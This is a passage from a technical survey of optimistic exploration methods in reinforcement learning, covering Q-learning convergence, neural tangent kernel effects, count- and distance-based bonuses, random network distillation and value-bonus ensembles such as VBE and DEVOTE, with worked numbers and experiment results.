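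2. It picks a direction outside that set and invents a reward for reaching it. Because transitions are deterministic, the regressions have no noise, so the agent can find a policy that goes as far as possible in that direction from almost every starting state.
3. If this policy often produces features outside the known set, the agent adds a new direction. There are only d dimensions, so it can do this at most d times per step of the episode.
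4. Once it has covered every step, it estimates the real rewards by regression and plans with those estimates.

The invented rewards play a part similar to that of optimistic values, which this algorithm does not use. The amount of data it needs is polynomial in d, H and the required precision, but still enormous. For d = H = 10, a single test in step 3 takes more than 10^16 episodes at the settings in the proof, even if the unspecified constant is 1 and the permitted loss is a tenth of the maximum.

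Another weakness of linear Bellman completeness is that adding a feature can break it, as Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Frozen Policy Iteration*. More features allow more linear functions, and the targets for the new functions may not be linear. They instead assume that the action values of every policy are linear, a condition that extra features cannot break.

The algorithm treats an action as familiar if its elliptical width is below a threshold. If every action in a state is familiar, the agent takes the greedy action. Otherwise, it takes one of the unfamiliar actions. After each episode, it finds the last unfamiliar action it took and records the total reward from that action to the end of the episode. Every later action was familiar, and the agent keeps its policy fixed in well-explored states, so the recorded total remains a valid sample of what the current policy would earn.

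This again requires deterministic transitions. The regret over K episodes is of order dH³√K. For d = H = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, this falls below the largest possible loss after about a million episodes. Ke and colleagues also ran a simple implementation on standard control tasks.

### Q-learning that settles on the wrong values

Q-learning with linear features may not reach the right values even when the features can represent them exactly. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) studies "optimistic training", in which the learning agent usually takes the action with the best current estimate but, with a small probability ε, draws an action from a fixed distribution. Despite its name, this method does not involve inflated values.

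Meyn proved that near-greedy training keeps Q-learning's weights bounded and guarantees that at least one solution exists, given a small enough ε and sufficiently greedy choices. If the agent instead collects data with a policy that ignores its estimates, the weights may grow without limit, or Q-learning may have no solution to converge to. Later work by Mehta and Meyn gives examples of both failures with a single feature.

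The solution may not be unique, however. Mehta and Meyn built a task with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75, in which the agent minimises costs. The first feature is the optimal cost of each action, so weights of (1, 0) represent it exactly. The second is the optimal cost in a different task. Near-greedy Q-learning has a second stable solution close to (0, 1), where the agent acts as if it were in that other task.

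The error persists because the agent's data fit the wrong weights perfectly. With weights of (0, 1), the agent takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, and both actions cost the same in the two tasks. The tasks differ in the cost of action 1 in state 0, which is 1.03 in the real task and 4.49 in the other. The agent estimates the total cost of that action at 8.57, compared with 6.56 for the one it takes. (The paper prints 3.56 for the second figure, but its costs and transition probabilities give 6.56.) The optimal total cost after action 1 is only 2.92. Because the agent is greedy, it never tries action 1 in state 0 and so never corrects its estimate, as in the first section.

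Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times with ε = 0.001 from a starting point between the two solutions, and about half the runs ended at each. When the agent chose actions entirely at random, there was only one solution, close to the correct weights. They suggest training several times and keeping the best policy.

Adding an elliptical bonus would not necessarily help. The two actions the agent keeps taking have feature vectors of about (4.94, 6.56) and (1.92, 3.68), which point in different directions. Together they provide data in both dimensions, so the width shrinks for every action, including the one the agent rarely tries. Although the task's features represent the optimal values exactly, LSVI-UCB's guarantee does not apply because this is not a linear MDP.

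## Why neural networks lose their initial optimism

A neural network is easy to make optimistic at the start. Its last layer usually adds a constant, the output bias, to each estimate, and setting that constant to G_max raises every estimate to about G_max. But exploration depends on the estimates for untried actions staying high while the agent learns about other actions, and ordinary training does nothing to keep them high.

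### How one update moves every estimate

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, worked out how far an update at one input changes the estimate at another. An input x here is a state together with an action. The gradient ∇Q(x) lists how much the estimate at x changes per unit change in each weight. An update at x with step size α and temporal-difference error δ changes the weights by αδ∇Q(x). For small steps, the estimate at another input x′ therefore changes by about

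αδ k(x′,x), where k(x′,x) = ∇Q(x′)ᵀ∇Q(x).

The function k is the neural tangent kernel. For a table, k is 1 if x and x′ are the same entry and 0 otherwise, so untried entries keep their starting values. For fixed features, it is the inner product of the two feature vectors. For a network, k is rarely zero, and it changes during training because the features do.

The output bias alone can cause the problem. Raising it by 1 raises the output by 1 for every input, so it adds 1 to k for every pair of inputs. Suppose the bias is the only weight that learns, the output starts at 100 for every input, the target is 0 and the step size is 0.1. After n updates on a single input, the output for that input is 100 × 0.9^n, which is 9.8 after 22 updates. The output for every other input is also 9.8, including those the agent has never encountered.

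A deep Q-network (DQN) has one output per action, each with its own bias, so updates that lower an action's estimate in one state also lower it in every other state. Once the agent has tried each action 22 times in a single state, it has lost 90% of its optimism about the whole task.

A real network spreads the correction over many weights. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, proved that in infinitely wide networks the kernel stays constant during Q-learning, even though the training batches and targets keep changing. Their formula for the kernel allows an exact calculation for a network with no biases and two hidden layers of ReLU units, which output either zero or a positive number. We add a fixed 100 to the network's output and ignore its random initial output.

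If the agent learns that one input is worth 0, its estimate for another input falls to 25 when the angle between them is 30°, to 55 at 60°, and to 77 at 90°. A linear estimate would not change at 90°.

The estimate for an input loses much more of its optimism when the agent has data on both sides of that input. Suppose the agent learns that two inputs at right angles to each other are both worth 0. The estimate for the input halfway between them falls to about 3, whereas learning only one of these values would have left it at 40.

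Generalisation can also raise the estimates for untried actions. Achiam and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which these estimates rise slightly, the learning targets spread the increase to other states, and generalisation raises the estimates for untried actions again, until the values diverge. An untried action can therefore have a high estimate even after the initial optimism has been lost.

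The PreQN algorithm rescales the errors in each training batch to cancel interference between the batch's inputs. This made training stable without the usual target network, a delayed copy of the network that supplies the learning targets. But it does not protect inputs outside the batch, which include all the actions the agent has never tried.

### Ten networks with the same starting value

In 2020, Rashid and colleagues showed the loss of optimism in a small regression task. They set the output biases of ten networks to 3 and trained them all on the same data points, with inputs between −2 and 2. After training, the networks gave very different outputs away from the data, so it was impossible to predict whether an unvisited input would look better or worse than a visited one.

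Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, found a similar loss when optimism comes from uncertainty instead of a high starting value. They trained an ensemble of ten networks on clusters of points and measured uncertainty by the spread of the networks' predictions. The spread collapsed between the clusters, where there were no data.

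A common remedy is to add a different fixed random network to each member of the ensemble. The trainable part of each member learns to cancel its random network where there are data, and elsewhere the random networks should keep the members' predictions different. With random ReLU networks, the spread of predictions still collapsed between clusters of data. These networks were almost straight lines over the range, so cancelling them at the clusters also cancelled them in between. When Diaz-Bone and colleagues used random sums of cosine waves instead, the spread remained and grew with distance from the data.

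Most deep agents do not start out optimistic. Standard weight initialisation gives outputs near zero, which is pessimistic if a task has no negative rewards. As in the two-armed bandit, a greedy agent may then settle on the first action it tries. A reward bonus for rarely tried actions makes this worse, because the agent receives the bonus only for actions it has taken.

### Adding the optimism outside the network

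OPIQ, the method that Rashid and colleagues proposed, leaves the network's pessimistic start alone and adds a separate term that the network cannot unlearn:

Q⁺(s,a) = Q(s,a) + C/(N(s,a) + 1)^M.

N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s. C sets the size of the added term, and M sets how fast it shrinks with each try. With C = 100 and M = 2, the term is 100 for an untried action, 25 after one try and 1 after nine.

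The agent takes the action with the highest Q⁺, which encourages it to try new actions. It uses the next state's highest Q⁺ in its learning target, which encourages it to return to states with untried actions. It also receives a reward bonus of β/√N.

OPIQ's design comes from UCB-H, where the first update to a table entry erases its starting value of H. Starting the entry at zero and adding H until the first try would have the same effect, and OPIQ's term approximates this when M is large. A network cannot replace an estimate in a single update, so a smaller M often works better because it makes the term last longer.

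For tables, Rashid and colleagues proved that with probability at least 1−p, the regret over T steps is of order

√(H⁴SAT log(SAT/p)) if M ≥ 1,

which matches UCB-H. If M is between 0 and 1, the bound has an extra term of order H^(1+M) SA T^(1−M). At M = 0.5 this term still grows only as √T, but at M = 0.1 it grows as T^0.9.

The proof also requires the reward bonus, because the added term shrinks at the same rate no matter how noisy the rewards are. Suppose each episode is a single choice between left, which gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and right, which always gives 0.05. With C = 1, M = 2 and no reward bonus, four zeros in a row reduce left's Q⁺ to 1/25, or 0.04, and the agent never tries it again. This happens in at least 65% of runs, although left is worth twice as much as right on average.

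### Three tests of OPIQ

The deep version of OPIQ adds the same terms to a DQN. Its first test was a chain of 100 states with a reward of 1 at the right end and 0.001 at the left. The action that moves the agent right differs from state to state, and an episode lasts 109 steps. Over 20 runs of 100,000 steps, OPIQ did best. A DQN with only the reward bonus did not reliably find the right end. Subtracting a constant from every reward failed at every setting, and those agents learned to collect the 0.001 reward instead. Setting the output bias to 1 and adding the reward bonus did much better than either of these two methods, so an optimistic bias can help in an easy case.

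It had very little effect in the second test, where the agent sees a maze as a 24 × 24 image and receives a reward of 10 at the goal. In eight runs of a million steps, only OPIQ and its variants found the goal.

In the maze, where the highest possible return was 10, OPIQ worked best with C set to 100 for choosing actions but only 0.01 in the learning targets. The targets therefore contained almost no first-visit optimism, and the reward bonus was probably the main thing drawing the agent towards distant unexplored places. Removing that bonus made OPIQ significantly worse, while removing the optimism from the targets mainly made the results less stable.

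The third test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and very few rewards. After 12.5 million steps, a quarter of the usual training time, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms, significantly more than any other method tested, and scored higher. These results come from only four runs.

OPIQ assumes that the agent can count its visits. For large tasks, Rashid and colleagues reduced each state to a short code and counted visits to each code. In Montezuma's Revenge, the code was an 11 × 8 version of the screen with eight shades of grey. They kept the counts in a table, so visits to one code did not affect the count of another.

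How well the added term works depends on how detailed these codes are. If they are too detailed, almost every state looks new, and the agent explores places where it could safely have relied on the network to generalise. If they are too coarse, a new state is given the count of an old one and loses its optimism. In the regression task, dividing the range into 50 bins raised the estimate for every input that was not very close to the data, while using six bins raised it only for inputs far away.

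### Measuring the distance to the nearest data

Lobel, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Initialization for Exploration in Continuous Control*, replaced counts with distances. Their method, DOIE, finds the distance d from an input to the nearest one the agent has already tried, and converts it into a "knownness" between 0 and 1:

κ = 1/(1 + (d/d₀)²).

The length scale d₀ reflects how quickly values change across the task. The agent then uses

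Q⁺ = κQ + (1−κ)Q_max

both to choose actions and in its learning targets, where Q_max is an upper limit on the return. For an input the agent has tried, κ is 1 and Q⁺ is the network's own estimate. At a distance of d₀ it is an equal mixture of the network's estimate and Q_max, and at 3d₀ it is 90% Q_max. Far from the data, the agent is thus optimistic by construction, unless the network's output there is extremely negative.

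However, a single try is enough to raise κ to 1. That suits tasks with little randomness, which Lobel and colleagues had in mind, but when rewards are noisy, the method provides no optimism for a second try.

In PointMaze, an agent has 50 steps to cross a two-dimensional maze, and a perfect agent needs about 25. Neither random moves nor ε-greedy training solved it within 5,000 episodes. Within 2,000 episodes, only DOIE and OMEGA, an earlier method that sets its own goals, reached the end, and OMEGA first did so nearly 300 episodes after DOIE. An optimistic output bias and OPIQ with counts over a grid of small cells both failed.

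Lobel and colleagues also tested DOIE on four simulated control tasks, which they made harder by starting each episode far from any reward. On three of them, DOIE outperformed every other method early in training. On the fourth, swinging up a pendulum, only random network distillation (RND) learned faster. RND rewards an agent for reaching states where one network cannot yet predict the output of a second, random network.

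An explicit Q_max also lets a designer add knowledge about the task. In Mountain Car, the car's top speed limits how soon it can reach the goal, which gives a lower Q_max far from the goal. Using this limit sped up learning considerably. A deliberately misleading limit, higher far from the goal, slowed learning, but the agent still found the solution in every run. Giving the agent similar information as extra rewards for progress worked in only three of ten runs, because the car kept driving straight at the hill instead of backing up to build speed.

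The method needs a meaningful measure of distance. In the Acrobot task, the numerical range of speeds is about 50 times that of positions, so Lobel and colleagues rescaled the features after each episode to have similar ranges. They also tuned d₀ separately for each task.

Images are harder to handle. In OPIQ's maze, moving the player changes exactly two pixels, so the images of any two positions are equally far apart, whether the positions are neighbours or at opposite corners. An agent could use distances between raw images to identify unvisited positions, but not to tell which of them resemble positions it has visited.

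### Shifting a network's rewards

In *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* (2022), Sun, Han and colleagues tried to get optimism from a network whose initial estimates are near zero, as they ordinarily are. They subtracted a constant from every reward, which is equivalent to starting with higher estimates, as it is with fixed features.

Sun and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car and four navigation tasks in small grid worlds, with ten runs each. A DQN with 0.5 subtracted from every reward explored better than an ordinary one. Adding RND's bonus to the rewards made the DQN worse. They explain that the bonus starts near 1 everywhere, which raises the values the network has to learn and so makes its initial estimates near zero more pessimistic. Subtracting 1 or 1.5 from the bonus made RND helpful, and 1.5 worked better.

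In one continuous-control experiment, three value networks were trained on the same data, with rewards shifted by −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and one of them was used at random for each episode. This method outperformed TD3, a standard algorithm, in all five simulated robot tasks. An ensemble with no shifts did worse in most of the tasks, so the shifts helped. But because the shifts average zero, the results support varied starting values more than optimism.

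Their argument requires the network to keep its starting value of about zero for inputs far from the data. A longer version of the paper, *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), acknowledges that this is an assumption for neural networks and says that a properly regularised network can satisfy it in practice, but does not test this. The DQN agents also used ε-greedy exploration, with ε falling from 0.9 to 0.05, so they did not depend on optimism alone.

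Reward shifts and raised starting values lead to the same weight updates, so the gradient calculation gives no reason to expect one to protect optimism better than the other. To compare the methods, suppose G_max is 100 and learning elsewhere has removed all of a network's optimism about an untried action.

| Source of optimism | Estimate for the untried action |
|---|---|
| Output bias that started at 100 | 0 |
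| Rewards shifted by −1, with γ = 0.99 | 0 on the original scale |
| OPIQ with C = 100 and M = 2 | 100, or 25 if the counter mistakes the state for one where the agent has tried the action once |
| DOIE with Q_max = 100 | 90 at a distance of 3d₀ from the data, 50 at d₀ |

In practice, networks may lose only part of their initial optimism. Sun and colleagues also trained agents on fixed sets of recorded data, where an agent cannot explore and may overrate actions missing from the data. Adding a constant to every reward, which makes the initial values more pessimistic, improved the results in all of these experiments, and subtracting a constant made them worse. This suggests that some of the initial offset survived for actions the agent had never seen. However, OPIQ's experiments on a chain and a maze suggest that too little may survive to drive exploration.

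### Greedy networks that explore anyway

Some neural network agents explore well without an added exploration method. Dauparas, Tomioka and Hofmann (2018), in *Depth and nonlinearity induce implicit exploration for RL*, trained a variant of DQN that always took the action with the highest estimated value. It learned Mountain Car, Acrobot and Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) about as well as ε-greedy agents did.

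In Mountain Car, performance depended on the network's architecture. A linear network never reached the goal, one with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units solved the task, and one with two such layers did slightly better. The randomly initialised networks could not reach the goal before training, so the exploration must have come from learning.

Dauparas and colleagues suggest that optimism is the reason. Initial value estimates near zero are optimistic in Mountain Car. A flexible network can lower its estimates for the valley floor and keep them high elsewhere, whereas a linear one lowers them across the whole task. This is compatible with the gradient account, in which networks lose different amounts of optimism depending on their kernel and their data.

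However, the same explanation does not work for Cartpole, where rewards are positive and initial values near zero are pessimistic. Dauparas and colleagues proposed running Mountain Car with a positive reward at the goal and zero elsewhere, which would remove the initial optimism. Lobel and colleagues later used rewards of this kind, and their base agent, a value network with ε-greedy exploration, never solved the task. But they also cut episodes to 80 steps and used a different type of network, so the failure cannot be attributed to the rewards alone.

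Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. They measured how often the highest-ranked action changes during training on 15 Atari games. In a typical DQN, a single update changed the highest-ranked action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 researchers how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Over a full training run of ten million updates, the highest-ranked action in an average state changes about a million times.

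Most of these changes do not improve the policy, but they make a greedy agent try many different actions. To measure the effect, Schaul and colleagues switched off two sources of exploration, separately and together:

- **No random actions.** After the first 2% of training, they set ε to zero. In many games the agent still learned well.
- **Little churn.** The agent acted on its target network, which changed only every 120,000 frames. Performance sometimes fell, even with random actions.
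- **Neither.** Performance collapsed in most games.

Retained optimism is not enough to explain the exploration, because the agent in the last case should then have explored too, after a short delay. Churn also explains the other results better. It can occur whatever the sign of the rewards, so it could explain the Cartpole result. It also dropped sharply when Schaul and colleagues replaced deep learning with a linear method, which fits the linear network's failure in Mountain Car. Both churn and optimism may contribute in Mountain Car.

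Neither policy churn nor random actions reliably solve hard exploration tasks. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favour actions whose estimates are already close to the best, so it is unlikely to take an agent through a long series of moves that all look bad. Ordinary DQN failed in OPIQ's maze even with random actions added.

Churn also requires a network that can keep changing. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the share of nearly inactive units in their agent's networks grew during training, until the agent stopped reaching new places. They restored exploration by regularly moving some of the networks' weights partway towards new random values. They applied these partial resets only to the networks that guided exploration, so the agent kept what it had learned about rewards.

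## Bonuses and upper bounds for neural networks

OPIQ and DOIE, the methods in the previous section that preserved optimism, rely on counts or distances that are hard to define well for images. Other methods use neural networks to measure how unfamiliar a state is. These networks can handle images, but they also generalise, so the measured unfamiliarity can fall even for states the agent has never visited.

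### Rewards for reaching unfamiliar states

A pseudo-count estimates how often the agent has seen a state, or states like it, from a model of how probable each state is. Let ρ be the model's probability for a state, and ρ′ its probability after one more training step on that state. For a simple counter with N visits to the state out of n in total, these would be N/n and (N+1)/(n+1). Solving for N gives

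N = ρ(1−ρ′)/(ρ′−ρ).

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced pseudo-counts and used them in a reward bonus modelled on MBIE-EB. A pseudo-count is calculated from how much a density model's probability for a state rises when the model trains on that state. If the probability rises from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If it rises only to 2.1%, the pseudo-count is about 20. According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the model's probability for a state must rise when it trains on that state, or the count is meaningless. The theory also needs the model's rate of learning to fall over time.

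*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced the probability model with a prediction task. In random network distillation (RND), a predictor network learns to match the output of a fixed random target network on the states the agent visits. The reward bonus is the squared difference between their outputs.

Earlier methods rewarded the agent for errors in predicting the next observation. An agent trained this way can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never predict the next picture. RND avoids this by predicting the output of a target network, which is a fixed function of the state.

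Burda and colleagues also estimated the return from bonuses separately from the return from the game's own rewards. This let the bonus return continue past "game over", so that a risky route to a new room did not look worse just because the agent might die. The return from game rewards still had to stop at "game over", because otherwise the agent might collect an easy reward, deliberately lose and repeat. The table gives average scores from 2018, with PPO as the base algorithm.

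| Game | PPO alone | PPO with next-observation bonus | PPO with RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the next-observation bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so near a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would see next.

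The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level but rarely finished it. The last two doors need two of the level's four keys, and the agent kept using its keys on nearer doors that gave an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that coordinate decisions over long periods.

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that RND's bonuses are uneven across states at the start and inconsistent after many updates. Its method replaces RND's single target with a random distribution of targets. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution. Its analysis assumes these distributions are independent across states, but the paper acknowledges that networks may give similar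 states similar distributions.

### Why reward bonuses arrive late

A reward bonus changes an action's estimated value only after the agent has taken the action. Suppose an agent can go left or right, both estimates start at zero, and the only reward is a bonus of 1/√n for the n-th try of each action. If a greedy agent tries left first, it never tries right, because every bonus is positive and so the estimate for left stays above zero.

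With a neural network, an update for left may also raise the estimate for right, but this isn't guaranteed. Burda and colleagues' agents did not depend on this effect, because PPO samples actions from a learned distribution. The bonus then encourages the agent to return to whatever it has found by chance.

Learning a separate value function for the bonuses, as RND does, does not solve the problem. ACB (Ash et al., 2022) measures uncertainty by the maximum over an ensemble of functions. In bandits, it adds this maximum directly to an action's estimate, which favours untried actions. In tasks with many states, it uses the maximum as a reward bonus instead, and Wahab and colleagues point out that this change removes its first-visit optimism.

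### Disagreement between networks

An agent can compute an upper bound before trying an action by training several value networks from different random starting weights. The bound is

(mean estimate) + β × (standard deviation of the estimates),

where β sets the amount of optimism. If five networks estimate an action's value at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 1.4. With β = 1, the bound is 6.4, so the agent prefers this action to one that all five networks value at 5.5. Optimistic Actor-Critic, which Ciosek and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a bound of this kind from two value networks in tasks with continuous actions.

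As the previous section showed, such networks can come to agree even where they have no data. Osband and colleagues introduced the usual remedy in 2018, when they added a fixed random network pₖ, called a random prior, to each trainable network fₖ:

Qₖ(s,a) = fₖ(s,a) + βpₖ(s,a).

Here β sets the size of the prior. They used these priors in Bootstrapped DQN, which picks one network at random for each episode and follows it greedily. Like the randomised agent in the first section, this is a form of Thompson sampling. With 20 networks whose random parts are normally distributed, the highest estimate for an untried action is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, so at least one network is likely to be optimistic.

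RND performs much the same calculation. Burda and colleagues note that its error corresponds to the spread of an ensemble with random priors trained to predict zero everywhere. The error therefore measures how much the agent has seen of a state and does not account for what might follow.

Training many networks takes a lot of computation. Osband and colleagues introduced epistemic neural networks, which instead use one network with an extra random input z. Each value of z selects a different function. An ordinary ensemble is the special case where z is the index of an ensemble member. Wahab and colleagues say that one version, the epinet, can match Bootstrapped DQN with much less computation but is arguably even harder to implement.

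An option that needs less computation is to treat the network's last hidden layer as fixed features and apply the linear-regression methods from earlier. Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, tested an agent that samples only its last-layer weights this way. On the deep-sea task with 20 rows, it lost 9,959 units of reward over 10,000 episodes, about as much as an agent that never finds the treasure. Vashishtha attributes this to the lower layers, which train only on unrewarded experience and can give unvisited states features close to zero. The uncertainty calculated from those features is then also close to zero.

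### The uncertainty Bellman equation

An agent that needs several steps to reach an unfamiliar place must also carry uncertainty back to earlier actions. The uncertainty Bellman equation, which O'Donoghue and colleagues published in 2018, does this with variances. If u(s,a) is the local uncertainty, the total U satisfies

U(s,a) = u(s,a) + γ² × (average U of the next state and action).

The discount is squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². The agent uses √U as its confidence radius. Adding variances avoids the overestimate that comes from adding a separate radius at every step, as in the ten-step plan in the section on linear regression.

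*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) describes how such equations give an upper bound on the uncertainty of a value in tasks that never return to the same state. It lists two open problems: the bound may be loose, and a network that learns U may underestimate it. The second resembles the problem with reward bonuses. The agent trains U on actions it has taken, so its value for an untried action depends on how the network happens to generalise.

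### Learning a value function with a known answer

In February 2026, Wahab and colleagues proposed Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors (VBE), which has the agent learn value functions whose correct values are already known. Where its predictions are still wrong, the agent needs more experience.

1. Create k random networks f₁, …, f_k and never train them. Create a trainable predictor f̂ᵢ with the same structure for each.
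2. In state s, take the action with the highest Q(s,a) + c·b(s,a), where b(s,a) is the largest of the k errors |f̂ᵢ(s,a) − fᵢ(s,a)| and c sets the scale.
3. Train Q on past transitions with the ordinary rewards and no bonus. The experiments use Double DQN, a version of DQN that chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with another.
4. Pick one predictor at random and train it by temporal-difference learning, with an artificial reward of

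   rᵢ = fᵢ(s,a) − γfᵢ(s′,a′),

   where a′ is the action with the highest Q in the next state.

The artificial reward makes fᵢ the correct value function. Along any path, the discounted rewards add up to

fᵢ(s₀,a₀) − γfᵢ(s₁,a₁) + γfᵢ(s₁,a₁) − γ²fᵢ(s₂,a₂) + …,

and everything except the first term cancels. Since each predictor has the same structure as its target, it can match the target exactly, so the bonus can shrink to zero. If the rewards themselves came from a random network, the agent would not know the true values and could not measure its error.

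If an agent trained each predictor to copy its target directly, as RND does, the error for an action would vanish once the predictor had learned the target for that action, even if the action led somewhere unexplored. With temporal-difference learning, once the predictor is consistent with its own targets, the error for an action is γ times the average error for the next one. If γ = 0.99 and the error at the end of a path is 1, the error ten moves earlier is still about 0.90.

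The error also depends on which policy supplies the next action. Zanger and colleagues, who had proposed the same artificial reward in May 2025, illustrate this with a chain of states in which the agent has only taken action a. If the policy always takes a, the predictor learns the right values and the error disappears. If the policy takes the untried action b in the third state, an error remains there and in the first two states.

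VBE uses the policy that is greedy for Q alone, without the bonus. An untried action therefore raises the bonuses of earlier actions only if it currently has the highest Q in its state. This could limit deep exploration, but the optimistic policy generally did worse on deep-sea grids when Wahab and colleagues tried it instead.

Zanger and colleagues proved that for infinitely wide networks, the squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value functions. Their method matched large ensembles on tasks where an agent learned from recorded data, without exploring, and had to reject goals it could not reach.

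### How high the bonuses start

Wahab and colleagues proved that VBE's initial values are optimistic with high probability if c is large enough. The proof assumes a last layer with n features, scaled so that each feature vector has length 1, and random weights with variance 1/n.

1. For any state and action, fᵢ and f̂ᵢ start as independent normal variables with variance 1/n, so their difference has variance 2/n.
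2. The largest of k such differences grows slowly with k. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, it is at least √(π/n) × √(ln(k/2) − ln ln(2/δ)).
3. The initial Q is also random but, with probability 1 − δ/2, no lower than −z/√n, where z is 1.64 for δ = 0.1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the optimistic value therefore exceeds a chosen level q_max if

c ≥ √(n/π) × (q_max + z/√n) / √(ln(k/2) − ln ln(2/δ)).

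The theorem as printed omits the square root in the denominator, but the proof requires it. With 50 features, 20 predictors, δ = 0.1 and q_max = 1, c must be at least 4.5. The guarantee holds for each state-action pair separately, not for all pairs at once.

The best settings in the experiments were far below this. In River Swim, where G_max is 100, Wahab and colleagues used 20 predictors and c = 1, while the formula requires about 360. In Sparse Mountain Car they used two predictors, but at δ = 0.1 the proof gives no guarantee with fewer than six. As with the game 2048, an agent can explore well with starting values lower than the theorem requires.

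### Optimistic initialisation by another route

VBE acts like optimistic initialisation, since its values start high everywhere and fall with experience. In a table where each episode is a single choice, a predictor's error after n updates with step size α is (1−α)^n of its starting size. The same fraction of an optimistic starting value remains in the value estimate.

The bonus therefore has the same weakness with noisy rewards. Because the artificial rewards do not depend on the real ones, the bonus shrinks just as fast for an action with unpredictable rewards as for one that always gives the same reward. In the one-state task where the better action sometimes gives −5, VBE's bonus could fade before the agent had enough data to judge that action.

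Keeping the optimism separate from Q lets the agent learn Q quickly while the bonus falls slowly. The bonus can be made to fall more slowly, for example, by using more predictors and still updating only one per step. A random function also varies between states, so learning it in one state need not remove the bonus in another. By contrast, lowering a network's output bias removes the same amount of optimism everywhere.

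### VBE against other methods

Wahab and colleagues first removed all rewards from the deep-sea task and counted how many states each agent visited in 10,000 episodes. They used a table, so the results did not depend on generalisation. VBE visited every state on every grid, including all 1,275 on the 50-row grid, and needed only one random value function. Bootstrapped DQN with 20 members visited every state on grids of 30 and 35 rows but not on larger ones. RND and ACB stopped finding new states early or found them very slowly. A version of VBE that copied the random functions directly visited more states than RND or ACB but fewer than full VBE, which supports the argument for temporal-difference learning.

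In four tasks with neural networks and rewards, VBE learned fastest and had the best final performance.

| Task | Bootstrapped DQN | RND and ACB |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse Mountain Car | slower than VBE | both failed to learn |
| Puddle World | slower than VBE | both competitive |
| River Swim | slower than VBE | RND competitive |
| Deep-sea with rewards | slower than VBE | ACB failed, and RND failed in most runs |

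They ran each method 30 times, or five times on the deep-sea task, and searched over ensemble sizes and bonus scales for each. More optimism helped VBE in River Swim but hurt it in Puddle World and Mountain Car, which need less exploration.

Wahab and colleagues also found an accidental source of optimism in River Swim. Its state is a single number, and ReLU networks with standard random initialisation tend to give higher values to larger inputs. In the usual version, larger numbers are closer to the better reward, so an untrained network already favours moving towards it. This made Bootstrapped DQN look better than it was. They reversed the numbering for their tests.

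On six Atari games, with three runs of 25 million steps each, VBE did better than Bootstrapped DQN on all six. It was slightly behind RND on Pitfall! and about level with it on Breakout, Pong and Qbert. On Gravitar, RND led early but then fell to VBE's level, and ACB overtook both. No method did well on Private Eye. First-visit optimism made a large difference in the small tasks, but the Atari results do not show a clear advantage over reward bonuses.

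There is no proof that VBE's bonuses reach zero while the agent's policy keeps changing, although they always did in these experiments.

### Three repairs in DEVOTE

In September 2026, Diaz-Bone and colleagues identified three ways neural networks misestimate uncertainty about values, and built DEVOTE to correct them.

**Uncertainty that collapses between data.** DEVOTE replaces random ReLU priors with the random cosine waves described in the previous section. A length scale ℓ sets how quickly the waves vary. The prior's values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 when the inputs are ℓ apart, and only 0.01 when they are 3ℓ apart.

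Diaz-Bone and colleagues cut a gap out of each of eight standard regression datasets and measured how well each method separated familiar inputs from badly predicted ones in the gap. The wave priors scored 0.84, ReLU priors 0.75 and a plain ensemble 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. However, the plain ensemble's uncertainty correlated better with the size of the errors than the wave priors' did (0.30 against 0.18).

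**Priors that leak into the learning target.** If a network's estimate is f + g, where g is the fixed prior, temporal-difference learning trains f as though the reward were

r + γg(s′,a′) − g(s,a).

With γ = 0.99, no real reward, g(s,a) = 0.8 and g(s′,a′) = −0.5, this "reward" is about −1.3. The prior therefore adds noise to the agent's estimate of real rewards, and Wahab and colleagues note that doubling the prior's scale quadruples the noise's variance. The expression is the negative of VBE's artificial reward, but VBE keeps that reward out of Q.

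DEVOTE also separates the two, with three trainable parts:

- A base network B learns ordinary values from the real rewards.
- A corrector C learns to cancel the prior, so |g + C| is small where the agent has data and larger elsewhere.
- A third network, N, learns the discounted sum of |g + C| over future steps.

In DEVOTE, the agent explores with B + β(|g + C| + N), averaged over several random priors. It can calculate |g + C| for an action before taking it, which gives DEVOTE first-visit optimism. N learns from the actions the exploring policy would take next, whereas VBE uses the greedy policy's actions.

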